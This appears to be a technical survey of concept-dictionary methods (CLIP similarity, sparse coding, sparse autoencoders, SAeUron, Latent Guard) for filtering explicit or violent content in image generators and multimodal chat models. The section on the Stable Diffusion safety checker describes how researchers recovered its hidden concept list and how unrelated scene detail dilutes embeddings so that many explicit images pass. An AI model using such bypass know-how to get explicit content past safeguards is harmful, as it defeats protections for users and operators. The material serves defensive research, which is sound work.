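# Concept dictionaries as content safety filters in image generators and multimodal models

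## How image models represent concepts and where a filter can act

Text-to-image generators and multimodal chat models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can produce material that their operators want to prevent, such as sexual images, gore or instructions for a crime. The common safeguard is a classifier that checks the finished output and blocks it if necessary. Another kind of safeguard works inside the model. As a neural network processes a prompt or a picture, it computes long lists of numbers called vectors, and certain directions among these vectors correspond, at least roughly, to concepts a person would recognize, such as "dog", "watercolor" or "nudity". A concept dictionary is a set of such directions. With one, an engineer can estimate how strongly "nudity" is present in the model's internal state, often before any picture exists, and can try to remove it.

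An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) or one patch of an image. An embedding is the vector an encoder produces for a text or an image. An encoder is a network that turns an input into numbers.

### CLIP and cosine similarity

Many image generators and chat models contain part of CLIP, a pair of encoders from OpenAI. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained one encoder for images and one for text on 400 million captioned images. For each batch of N image-caption pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false pairings. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

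The similarity measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite, regardless of their lengths.

CLIP places a caption and its image close together, so embedding a concept's name gives a vector for that concept without further training. To recognize dogs, one can embed the phrase "a photo of a dog" and look for images whose embeddings have a high cosine similarity to it. With this method, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labeled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

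Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* that image and text embeddings lie on two separate cones. Two images tend to have a clearly positive cosine similarity, while an image and a text tend to have one near zero, so a threshold that works for prompts may not work for images. To test whether concepts add up, they pasted two pictures into opposite corners of a blank image and compared its embedding with a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings. On ImageNet the best weights were close to one half each, but the cosine similarity between the sum and the real embedding was only 0.76. For pairs of captions it was 0.88. Concepts in CLIP are therefore approximately additive, and a filter that relies on adding them will be subject to the same error.

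### How a diffusion model draws

Most image generators in this line of research are diffusion models. During training, the developers add random noise to real images and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and subtracts a little of it. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) greatly reduced the computation required by running this process on compressed images. An autoencoder shrinks images to a small grid of numbers, the model denoises that grid, and a decoder expands the result to pixels. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most of the experiments, has this design.

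The prompt comes in through a text encoder, which turns it into one vector per token. In Stable Diffusion this is typically CLIP's text encoder, as *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) notes. The denoiser, a network of the type known as a U-Net, then consults those vectors at every step through its cross-attention blocks. At each position of the unfinished image, a block computes a query vector from the activation there, and it computes a key and a value vector from each token of the prompt. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d the length of a query, the block's output is

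softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The softmax turns the query's match with each key into weights that sum to one, so each position receives its own weighted mix of the prompt's tokens. A patch that is becoming a face can give most of its weight to the word "woman", and a background patch to "beach".

A concept may therefore be present in the prompt embedding, in the weights that produce keys and values, and in the denoiser's activations. The prompt does not have to mention it. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images from the prompt "<country> body" for each of 50 countries, and counted explicit nudes with an automatic detector. On average, the detector flagged 35% of the images; for "japanese body" it flagged over 75%. No word in that prompt would trigger a keyword filter. The association came from the training data, where a search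 for the images nearest to "japanese body" returned almost only inappropriate material.

### How a chat model reads a picture

LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses the usual arrangement in its simplest form. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a set of feature vectors. A trained projection matrix converts each of these into a vector the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model receives these "visual tokens" in one sequence with the tokens of the user's question and writes its answer word by word. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a version in which a small multi-layer network replaces the matrix, and the CLIP encoder stays frozen while the developers train this network.

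A harmful request can come from the image, the text or the combination of the two, and in each case it is represented in the language model's activations. The vision encoder is often an off-the-shelf CLIP, so a change to CLIP carries over to systems that use the changed version.

### Output classifiers and internal filters

An output classifier checks the finished image, so it works with any generator and needs no knowledge of its internals. Stable Diffusion ships with one, a safety checker that withholds an image after generation. Such a classifier can only block an image, even when a picture of the same scene with clothed people might have served the user. Anyone who runs an open model can also switch it off. For chat models, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* that response filtering requires repeated queries and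 so more computation.

A filter on internal concepts needs access to the model's weights and activations (white-box access). This access lets it change what the model produces. It can act in five places.

| Place | What the filter does there | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt embedding | Removes or shifts the concept in the text encoder's output | Once per prompt, before denoising |
| Denoiser activations | Subtracts the concept at chosen blocks | During denoising, usually at many steps |
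| Weights | Retrains the generator or edits it by formula so that it no longer responds to the concept | Once, before release |
| Shared encoder | Retrains CLIP so that harmful inputs get embeddings close to those of safe ones | Once, for every system that adopts the new encoder |
| Chat-model activations | Subtracts the concept in the layers of the language model | While the model reads and answers |

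*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) classifies concept erasure methods by the component they modify. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) describes text-encoder changes as light and efficient, and cites the need for spatially precise control as a reason to intervene deeper, in cross-attention and the U-Net. A patch-by-patch filter can in principle alter one figure in a crowd, which is hard to do by changing the whole prompt.

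Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. According to *TEA* (2026), retraining gives lasting removal but is often expensive and may degrade unrelated images, while methods that act at run time, such as steering, add overhead to each query and remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

Nearly all of this work is described as "concept erasure", a term that covers two different claims. Suppression means that the concept no longer appears in outputs for the tested prompts. Strict erasure means that the model can no longer produce the concept, which is much harder to show.

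### What a concept dictionary contains

A concept dictionary is a matrix D whose columns d1, d2, …, dn, called atoms, are directions in a model's activation or embedding space. Each atom should stand for one concept. The aim is to write an activation x as a combination of a few atoms, x ≈ Dc, where the coefficients in c give the amount of each concept. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) sets three requirements for such a decomposition: it should reconstruct the activation accurately, use few atoms, and use atoms that match concepts people understand. Dictionaries usually have more atoms than the space has dimensions, so the atoms cannot all be perpendicular to one another, and this causes much of the trouble with concept filters.

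A dictionary's atoms can be built from words. Bhalla and colleagues took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION, a web-scraped image collection, and embedded each with CLIP's text encoder, which gives every atom a label from the start. But they first removed captions marked as unsafe for work, so the concepts a safety filter most needs may be missing until someone adds them. The method also works only for models with a text encoder that shares a space with the activations being analyzed.

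Atoms can also come from a difference of means. One collects examples that contain the concept and examples that do not, runs the model on both, and subtracts the averages:

d = mean(x with the concept) − mean(x without it)

This works at any layer of any model. Luo, Yang and colleagues used the activation at the last token of the input to build about 15,000 atoms for chat models from more than 400,000 captioned images. Each atom depends on the examples used to build it. If the nude pictures are mostly photographs and the others are mostly drawings, the "nudity" atom will partly represent photographs.

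The remaining route is to let a network find the atoms. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few atoms, without labels. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, worked out the version now common in this literature, the TopK SAE. With an encoder matrix E, a decoder matrix D and an offset b, it computes

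z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

and training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖², the squared reconstruction error. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The columns of D are the atoms, and each entry of z belongs to a feature, whose value tells how strongly its atom is present. Earlier SAEs obtained sparsity by adding a penalty λ‖z‖₁, proportional to the sum of the feature values, which had the side effect of shrinking all values toward zero.

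Reconstruction error can substantially degrade a model's performance. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an SAE of 16 million features, the model's language performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. A filter that passed on x̂ in place of x would damage everything the model does. Practical filters therefore edit the chosen features and add the error x − x̂ back unchanged, as Cywiński and Deja (2025) do in *SAeUron*, an SAE-based filter for Stable Diffusion. However, any trace of the concept in the error term then passes through the filter.

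SAEs also suffer from dead features, which stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, and found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error.

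The features that do activate still have no labels, so someone has to find out which of them respond to nudity. There is also no unique set of features to find. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, stress that many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or initialization produce quite different atoms. Low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that an SAE has isolated the concept a filter needs.

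### Taking a concept out

An SAE computes its coefficients directly. For a dictionary of named words or mean differences, one has to solve for them, and the standard way is sparse coding: choose the c that minimizes

½‖x − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁

The squared term penalizes error, the other term penalizes using many atoms, and λ sets the balance between them. Bhalla and colleagues also require the coefficients to be non-negative because, they argue, a negative amount of "tiger" has no meaning. They use 5 to 20 atoms per image. To remove a concept, one subtracts its term from x and leaves the rest unchanged.

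Orthogonal projection needs only the unwanted direction, not a full dictionary. For an atom d of length 1, it replaces an activation x with x − (x·d)d, which removes the component of x along d. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024), whose *PaCE* method is for language models, argue that this removes too much whenever concepts overlap, as when removing "red" from an activation for "red apple".

A case with numbers makes the difference plain. Let the atom for "person" be d1 = (1, 0) and the atom for "nudity" be d2 = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6, since in the training pictures nudity always comes with a person. Take an activation with two units of "person" and one of "nudity":

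x = 2·d1 + 1·d2 = (2.6, 0.8)

Sparse coding with a negligible penalty recovers the coefficients, 2 for "person" and 1 for "nudity". Dropping the "nudity" term leaves (2, 0), which is two units of "person".

Projection begins with the dot product x·d2 = 2.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2. It subtracts 2.2 units of d2, although x contained only one, and leaves (1.28, −0.96). The other 1.2 units were the part of "person" that lies along "nudity". Anything that reads the activation along d1 now gets 1.28, whereas the person alone would give 2. The result equals 2·d1 − 1.2·d2, a person with a negative amount of nudity, and such a vector may never have occurred in the model's normal use. Projection removes too much because it leaves out the "person" atom. Luo, Ding and colleagues prove that their method reduces to projection when the dictionary contains only the unwanted concepts and the penalty is absent.

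After the sparse coding edit, the vector (2, 0) still has a cosine of 0.6 with d2, down from 0.81. A detector that compares activations with the "nudity" direction may therefore still fire at a fully clothed person, and a later layer that measures nudity the same way will still detect some. Projection reduces that measurement to exactly zero. Which edit is right depends on how the rest of the network uses the vector, which can't be determined from the dictionary alone.

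The result of sparse coding also depends on λ and on which atoms the dictionary contains. With λ = 0.2, the coefficients in the example shrink to 1.875 and 0.875, so subtracting the "nudity" term leaves an eighth of the nudity. Worse, suppose the dictionary has a third atom, "life drawing", that points exactly along x. Representing the activation with that atom alone incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using the other two, so the coefficient of "nudity" drops to zero, and a filter that lists "life drawing" as harmless removes nothing.

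On real embeddings, the edit can weaken one concept with little effect on others. When Bhalla and colleagues set the coefficients for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for celebrity portraits, accuracy at identifying who wore glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell from 97% to 96%.

### The yardsticks

Most safety tests of image generators use I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), which Schramowski and colleagues published with *Safe Latent Diffusion*. It consists of 4,703 prompts from real users that tend to yield images of nudity, violence and similar content, often when the user didn't ask for it. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) criticizes I2P for lacking an objective standard of what counts as safe.

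Their own benchmark, UnlearnCanvas, avoids the difficulty by using harmless concepts with known labels. It contains photographs of 20 kinds of object, each redrawn in 60 artistic styles; Cywiński and Deja, among others, test on 50 of the styles. An experimenter removes one style or object from a version of Stable Diffusion trained on these pictures, and a classifier then labels the images it generates. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images prompted with the removed concept in which the classifier no longer finds it. In-domain retention is the share of correct images for other concepts of the same kind, such as the remaining styles after Van Gogh's is removed. Cross-domain retention is the same share for concepts of the other kind, in this case the objects. The labels are reliable, but success at removing a painting style is only indirect evidence that a method can remove nudity.

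To measure nudity, researchers mostly count detections by NudeNet, a network that marks exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.6, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to reduce false alarms, and uses a CLIP-based classifier called Q16 for other kinds of inappropriate content. The list of body parts matters even more than the cut-off. *Beyond Text Prompts* counts feet, armpits and bellies as nudity. In *ScaleErasure* (2026), which studies a generator that is not a diffusion model, the unprotected model produced 1,042 detections on I2P, of which 711 were armpits, bellies or feet. After treatment with UCE, a method that rewrites cross-attention weights by formula, the total fell to 646, even though detections of female breasts rose from 283 to 303 and of genitalia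 from 3 to 22.

*VisualErase* (2026) reports that the detector, NudeNet, also mistakenly flags things such as blurred patches, male torsos, armor and puppets. Under one adversarial attack, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images from the treated model, while a stricter protocol, which counts an image only if explicit anatomy is recognizable, flagged none. In a check against known answers, the stricter protocol raised no false alarms but missed four of 19 explicit images.

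## Matching images and prompts against a list of concept vectors

The simplest way to use a concept dictionary as a safety filter, without changing the generator, is to compare each image or prompt with a list of concept vectors and block it if it is too close to any of them. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker works this way.

Such a filter has several advantages. Once an encoder has turned an image into an embedding of 768 numbers, comparing it with 20 concept vectors takes about 15,000 multiplications, which is negligible next to generating the image. An engineer can add a concept by embedding a phrase and picking a threshold, without labeled examples or retraining. If the list is public, anyone can read what the filter blocks, and the operator can tell a user which entry caused a refusal. The filter does not change the images produced by harmless requests that pass it. *Wukong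 Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025) argues that a filter also has commercial value, because a service can offer explicit images to only some subscribers, which is impossible once the provider has removed the concept from the model.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The checker came without documentation. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the source code what version 1.4 does:

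1. After generation, CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into an embedding.
2. The checker computes the cosine between this embedding and three "special care" vectors, which stand for depictions of children. If any cosine exceeds its threshold, the checker lowers all the thresholds in the next step by 0.01. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has this condition the wrong way round.)
3. The checker computes the cosine between the embedding and 17 vectors for unsafe concepts. Each has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22.
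4. If any cosine exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image.

The thresholds are far below the maximum of 1 because each comparison is between an image and a text, which CLIP keeps in separate cones. The cosines fall in a narrow range, so a difference of 0.01 can change the result. An image with a cosine of 0.185 to "nude", whose threshold is 0.19, normally passes. If the image also matches a special care vector, the threshold drops to 0.18 and the checker blocks it.

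The developers published the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them, saying they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. This gave up one of the main advantages of a list, which is that people can read it. Rando and colleagues recovered most of the words anyway. They ran CLIP's text encoder over lists of common English words, profanities, body parts and popular Reddit forums, and looked for embeddings with a cosine similarity of 1 to a stored vector. The search took about a minute on one GPU and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. A copy of the list later found in a LAION code repository confirmed the result.

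All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex. The checker let through violence and gore, including violence against children. Anyone who knows about this gap could easily close it by adding vectors for violence.

False alarms are harder to fix because they can come from associations in CLIP that nobody can find by reading the concept list. For a harmless prompt requesting a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked the image in 8 of 15 runs with different random seeds. It blocked nothing when the prompt used Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" instead. CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw". Some abstract images also matched both "nude" and a special care concept.

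The filter also has trouble with small details, because the whole image gets a single vector. Suppose an explicit picture has a cosine of 0.25 with "nude", a street scene has a cosine of 0.05, and the two pictures' cosine with each other is 0.5. Because CLIP is roughly additive, an image that combines them has an embedding close to their average. This average has a length of √((1 + 0.5)/2) ≈ 0.87, so its cosine with "nude" is 0.15/0.87 ≈ 0.17, below all 17 thresholds. Rando and colleagues found that unrelated detail in a scene reliably weakened the filter in practice, and with one such prompt about half of the explicit images got through. They suggest cutting the image into segments and checking each, or fine-tuning CLIP so that explicit content has more weight in the embedding.

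Later tests found the checker mediocre. *UnsafeBench* (2024) reports its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe images it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, as 0.833 on real-world images but 0.727 on the AI-generated images it is meant to check. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three checkers with human labels on 400 generated images. The Stable Diffusion checker matched the human labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and a service called Moderation API on 89.2%. The Stable Diffusion checker's low agreement is probably due in part to its concept list, which covers only sexual content, whereas the annotators labeled images simply as safe or unsafe.

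### Matching the prompt instead

Filtering prompts avoids generating images that would be blocked anyway. The crudest filter, a blacklist of words, misses synonyms. Comparing CLIP text embeddings works only slightly better, because a long prompt's embedding depends on all its words, most of which are harmless.

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar et al., 2024) adds a small trained network on top of the frozen text encoder. For each blacklisted concept, a cross-attention block takes its query from the concept and its keys and values from the prompt's tokens. If the concept is "murder", for example, the word "murdered" can get most of the weight and "a man gets" almost none. The block produces a prompt embedding specific to that concept, and the filter blocks the prompt if this embedding is close enough to the concept's own.

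For training, a language model wrote unsafe prompts around 578 concepts, along with a harmless twin for each. The twin of "a man gets murdered" might be "a man gets kissed". Training pulls the unsafe prompt toward its concept and pushes the twin away. The twins turned out to be essential. Without them, the AUC on prompts with synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607. (The AUC is the probability that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

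The table gives the accuracy on 145 concepts that were on the blacklist but not in the training data. Half of the prompts were safe.

| Method | Prompt contains the listed word | Prompt contains a synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Word blacklist | 89.5% | 48.2% |
| Cosine of CLIP text embeddings | 67.2% | 57.2% |
| Language model asked to classify the prompt | 74.6% | 75.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% |

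The language model took 0.383 seconds per prompt. Latent Guard added about a millisecond and 13 MB of memory with 578 concepts on its list.

An operator can thus extend the blacklist without retraining, but the filter's accuracy depends on how many concepts the list contains. On a separate set of prompts, also called Unsafe Diffusion, accuracy fell from 79% to 60% when Liu and colleagues removed half of the concepts, and to 55% when they kept only a tenth. They also trained a classifier with the same architecture on the same data to label prompts as safe or unsafe without a list. Its accuracy was 74%, lower than matching against the full list but much higher than matching against half of it. The order was the same on a second set of prompts.

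Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AEIOU*, argue that a filter on the text encoder's final output comes too late. Each layer of the encoder has several attention heads, which gather information from the tokens in parallel before the layer merges their results. Some heads separate harmful from harmless prompts clearly, and the merging mixes their signal with everything else. AEIOU therefore computes one direction per head:

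u = S⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

Here the μ's are the head's average outputs on the two groups of prompts, and S measures how much prompts vary within each group. This is a difference of means with less weight on dimensions in which prompts vary a lot. A new prompt's score is its projection onto u, averaged over all heads.

With 2,000 training prompts, AEIOU reached an accuracy of 99%, compared with 76% for Latent Guard and 82% for OpenAI's moderation service, and it took 0.64 milliseconds per prompt. With only ten training prompts, it reached 96%. These figures probably overstate its accuracy. All the harmless prompts were captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and Wang and colleagues had removed any with sensitive words. Many of the harmful prompts came from I2P and were written by users of image generators, so the two groups differ in style as well as content. AEIOU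 flagged 97% of the milder I2P prompts, while OpenAI's service flagged 2%, but a detector could get such a result partly by distinguishing captions from image-generator prompts. A fairer test would use harmless prompts from the same users. AEIOU also needs example prompts for each new category, whereas Latent Guard needs only a word.

### Comparing a prompt with groups of examples

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the prompt with sets of examples instead of single concepts. A small trained network transforms CLIP's text embedding of the prompt. The filter then retrieves the 11 most similar harmful examples and the 11 most similar harmless ones from a stored collection, computes the prompt's overall similarity to each set, and passes these two numbers to a small classifier. If the filter uses only the nearest example, one suggestive word in an innocent prompt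 can cause a false alarm. Retrieving 20 or more adds examples that have cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.17 with the prompt and overlap with harmless content.

When a prompt is flagged, Disciplined Diffusion still generates the image. It then adds noise to one patch at a time and measures how far the image's similarity to the harmful neighbors drops. It blurs the patches that cause the largest drops and returns the rest of the image unchanged. A false alarm therefore blurs part of the image instead of blocking all of it, and an attacker probing the filter no longer gets a clear yes or no.

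On four sets of prompts, this removed between 96.7% and 99.7% of NudeNet's detections, while Stable Diffusion's safety checker removed between 71.2% and 74.7%. However, the results are not fully consistent. For the same prompts, the full system removed 99.5% in the main comparison but 92.8% in a test of its components. In the component test, blocking every flagged prompt removed only 74.5% of the nudity, but in another experiment the retrieval step flagged 98% to 99% of these prompts, so blocking them should have removed nearly all of the nudity. It is therefore unclear how much set-level retrieval improves on single similarities. The experiment on flag rates also covered only harmful prompts, so it did not measure false alarms.

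### Checking the unfinished image

The same prompt can produce a harmless image with one random seed and an explicit one with another, so even a perfect reading of the prompt is sometimes not enough to tell whether the image will be explicit. Wukong, the system of Liu, Zhang and Long, checks the image while it is still mostly noise. They gave Stable Diffusion a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first denoising step and switched to a dog on the grass for all later steps. The finished picture still contained blood, so the early steps evidently determine much of the content.

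Wukong runs the generator for a few steps, typically no more than 10 out of 50. It then uses the generator's own cross-attention weights to compare words for seven kinds of harmful content, such as "violence" and "sexual", with every position in the unfinished image. This reverses the usual direction of attention, so each concept distributes its attention weight over the image positions. Most of the weight for "violence" can fall on one bloody corner, which should reduce the dilution that occurs when a single vector represents the whole image. A small trained network then uses the result to classify the image.

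Liu, Zhang and Long found this more accurate than prompt filters and about as accurate as filters on finished images, with much less computation. However, someone has to label images to train the last layers. The method in *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) saves less computation but intervenes less deeply in the generator. Its CLIP-style encoder works on the compressed image, so a filter can reject the image before the decoder runs.

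### A readable list of concepts for each image

The safety checker scores each concept separately, so it cannot account for other concepts that might explain the image. In the earlier example with two atoms, an image of a clothed person has a cosine of 0.6 with "nudity", which is perhaps enough to trigger a block, whereas sparse coding finds one unit of "person" and no "nudity".

SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, could supply such a filter for CLIP. It subtracts the average image embedding from the image's embedding and the average concept embedding from every concept vector, which brings the image and concept cones together. It then uses sparse coding to find the coefficient of each concept. A filter would block the image if the coefficient of a forbidden word exceeded a limit. A moderator could also read the image's other concepts, which would make it easy to tell a picture described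 as "woman, swimwear, beach" from an explicit one.

One of the researchers' analyses suggests that SpLiCE's decomposition would pick up content relevant to moderation, although they did not build a filter. In CIFAR100, a standard image collection, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". A manual check found that at least 70 of the 600 pictures in that class showed women in bikinis or underwear or partly undressed. SpLiCE detected this content without any labels. A filter would need the sexual vocabulary that the researchers removed from the dictionary. Restoring it should be simple, since adding the names of ImageNet's classes to the dictionary significantly raised accuracy on ImageNet.

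Sparse coding does not fix dilution, because the sparsity penalty λ removes weak concepts. If the atoms are perpendicular to one another, a concept's coefficient is its dot product with the embedding minus λ, or zero if that is negative. A small explicit detail in a busy picture is therefore among the first things to disappear from the list. Separately, a poster with a rude word on it could set off the filter. For a photograph of a sign, SpLiCE returned the words on the sign, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that CLIP gives text priority over objects.

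An SAE trained on CLIP embeddings would do the same job with learned atoms. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained one to reconstruct each embedding at several levels of sparsity at once, so that a few features capture the coarse content and further ones add detail. They named features after the word whose CLIP embedding is closest to the feature's atom. They verified over 120 concepts in this way, out of thousands of features, and used them to search for images and study gender bias. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) is closer to moderation, since it uses a language model to pick out directions in CLIP's weights that stand for hate, violence, sexual content and four other categories. But the method then removes or inverts these directions to make image search safer, so it is more like retrained encoders such as Safe-CLIP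 than a filter that flags images.

### Atoms that respond to only one modality

Naming features by comparing them with words assumes that a feature means the same thing for texts and images, which is often false for SAEs. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) calls a dictionary "modality-split" if an image and a text never activate the same feature, even when the text describes the image. Ordinary SAEs on CLIP are partly split in this way, since many of their features activate only for images or only for texts. If someone finds a "nudity" feature using prompts and then screens images with it, the filter may never flag anything. This failure would be easy to miss, because a working filter also flags nothing when every image is harmless.

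When Kaushik and colleagues matched images to class names by their SAE feature values instead of their CLIP embeddings, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.6% to 30.3%. The names assigned to SAE concepts can also be misleading. In a blond hair classifier that they trained on CLIP embeddings, the concepts from a standard SAE that contributed most to its decisions included "cactus" and "polar bear".

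They also prove that, as long as the embeddings of matching images and texts have a positive similarity, any split dictionary can be expanded into one in which matching pairs share features, at the cost of extra atoms and one more active feature per embedding. The split is therefore not forced on the SAE by CLIP. It comes at least partly from training on reconstruction error alone, which gives no reward for sharing. Their remedy is to train on image-caption pairs with an additional loss,

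Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

where zᵢ and wᵢ are the values of feature i for the image and for its caption. If both activate the same feature with a value of 1, the loss is √2 ≈ 1.41. If they activate two different features, it is 2. During training, the method also switches off the same random subset of features for both members of a pair, so that they have to choose from the same remainder. More features then responded to both modalities, and the leading concepts for blond hair became mostly blond women. But ImageNet accuracy recovered only to 37.3%, still far below CLIP's own.

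An image filter can avoid the problem more directly by selecting features based on their response to labeled harmful images and using words only to name them. But this requires the labeled examples that a concept list was supposed to make unnecessary, and anyone who has them can also train an ordinary classifier on the same CLIP embeddings. Such a classifier is the obvious baseline, but no published test appears to compare an SAE-based image moderation filter with one, so it is unknown whether the readable list reduces accuracy, or by how much.

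## Switching off concept features while the image is being made

If the dictionary describes the generator's own activations, a filter can turn down the "nudity" features while the image is being generated, and the user still gets a picture. Most filters of this kind use an SAE, and their developers see several advantages over retraining the generator. The weights don't change, so removing the SAE restores the original model. The filter changes only a handful of features out of thousands, and an engineer can check beforehand what they respond to. One SAE also contains features for many concepts, so filtering another concept only requires selecting more features, whereas many retraining methods produce a new model for each removed concept.

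### Where SAeUron puts its autoencoder

Cywiński and Deja built SAeUron for Stable Diffusion. To decide where to place the SAE, they disabled the U-Net's cross-attention blocks one at a time and checked how the images changed. Disabling up.1.1 degraded objects the most, and disabling the neighboring block, up.1.2, removed almost all of the artistic style. They therefore trained one SAE on the output of up.1.1 to remove objects and another on the output of up.1.2 to remove styles.

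Such a block outputs a 16 × 16 grid of vectors, one per image patch, each containing 1,280 activations. The SAE treats every patch as a separate example and ignores its position. It has 20,480 features, of which 32 are active per patch on average. Training enforces this average across a whole batch of patches, so a detailed patch can use more features than a plain background patch.

The training activations came from all 50 denoising steps, recorded for short prompts about the 20 objects of UnlearnCanvas, many with a style added. Earlier researchers had trained a separate SAE for each step. A single SAE can cover the whole process, but some of its features are active mostly in the early steps and others in the middle and late ones, so SAeUron selects features separately for each step.

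The two SAEs leave 18% of the variance in the object block's activations unexplained, and 20% in the style block's. SAeUron adds this unexplained part back unedited.

### Choosing the features

To find the features for a concept c, Cywiński and Deja run the generator on prompts with the concept (the set D_c) and without it (D_¬c). Let μ(i, t, D) be the average value of feature i at step t over the examples in D. The feature's score is

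score(i, t, c) = μ(i, t, D_c) / Σⱼ μ(j, t, D_c) − μ(i, t, D_¬c) / Σⱼ μ(j, t, D_¬c)

Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity, with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. If a feature accounts for 6% of the activity in pictures of dogs and 1% in other pictures, its score for "dog" is 0.05. Nearly all features score close to zero, and SAeUron edits only the few with the highest scores.

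The score is a difference, so a feature that rises from 10% to 15% gets the same score as one that rises from zero to 5%, even though the first is active in every picture. Cywiński and Deja reduce this problem by excluding the 1% of features that are active most often. The score also depends on the choice of comparison prompts. For nudity, Cywiński and Deja looked for features that respond to "naked man" and "naked woman" but not to captions of everyday photographs. A feature for bare skin, or for a single figure filling the frame, might also pass that test.

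The selected features are fairly easy to interpret. Those for dogs respond to parts such as ears and paws. When the researchers showed GPT-4o pictures of rabbits with the active patches highlighted, it described the features as detecting faces, eyes and ears. An engineer inspecting the filter therefore sees animal parts and has to judge whether they belong only to the animal in question.

### Why zero is not enough

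The title of this section is slightly misleading, because SAeUron does not set the selected features to zero. It gives them a negative value. With f for the feature's current value and γ for a negative multiplier, the rule is

f → γ · μ(i, t, D_c) · f, if f > μ(i, t, D)

and f stays unchanged otherwise. Here D is the whole validation set, with and without the concept. The condition is meant to prevent edits where the feature is only weakly active.

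The earlier activation has two units of "person" and one of "nudity", so x = 2·d1 + 1·d2 = (2.6, 0.8). Suppose γ is −1, and the "nudity" feature has a mean of 2 on validation pictures with nudity and is 0 on the rest. If one validation picture in ten shows nudity, the feature's overall mean is 0.2. The current value of 1 is above this mean, so the rule applies, and the new coefficient is −1 × 2 × 1 = −2. The activation becomes 2·d1 − 2·d2 = (0.8, −1.6).

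Setting the coefficient to zero would have left (2, 0), which is the person alone. After SAeUron's edit, a layer that reads the activation along d1 gets 0.8 instead of 2. Even orthogonal projection, which removed too much in the earlier example, left 1.28. SAeUron's edit leaves −2 times the nudity atom in the activation, which also lowers the reading for "person" because the two atoms overlap.

Cywiński and Deja's tuning data show why they accept this. They tried multipliers from 0 to −30 on 1 to 30 features for cats, dogs and towers. With a multiplier of 0, the classifier stopped recognizing the removed object in at most 8.7% of images, however many features they switched off, compared with 97% at the best negative settings. The top-scoring features evidently carry only part of what the generator uses to draw a cat. The rest may be in other features, in the reconstruction error or in other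 blocks, and the negative value has to outweigh it.

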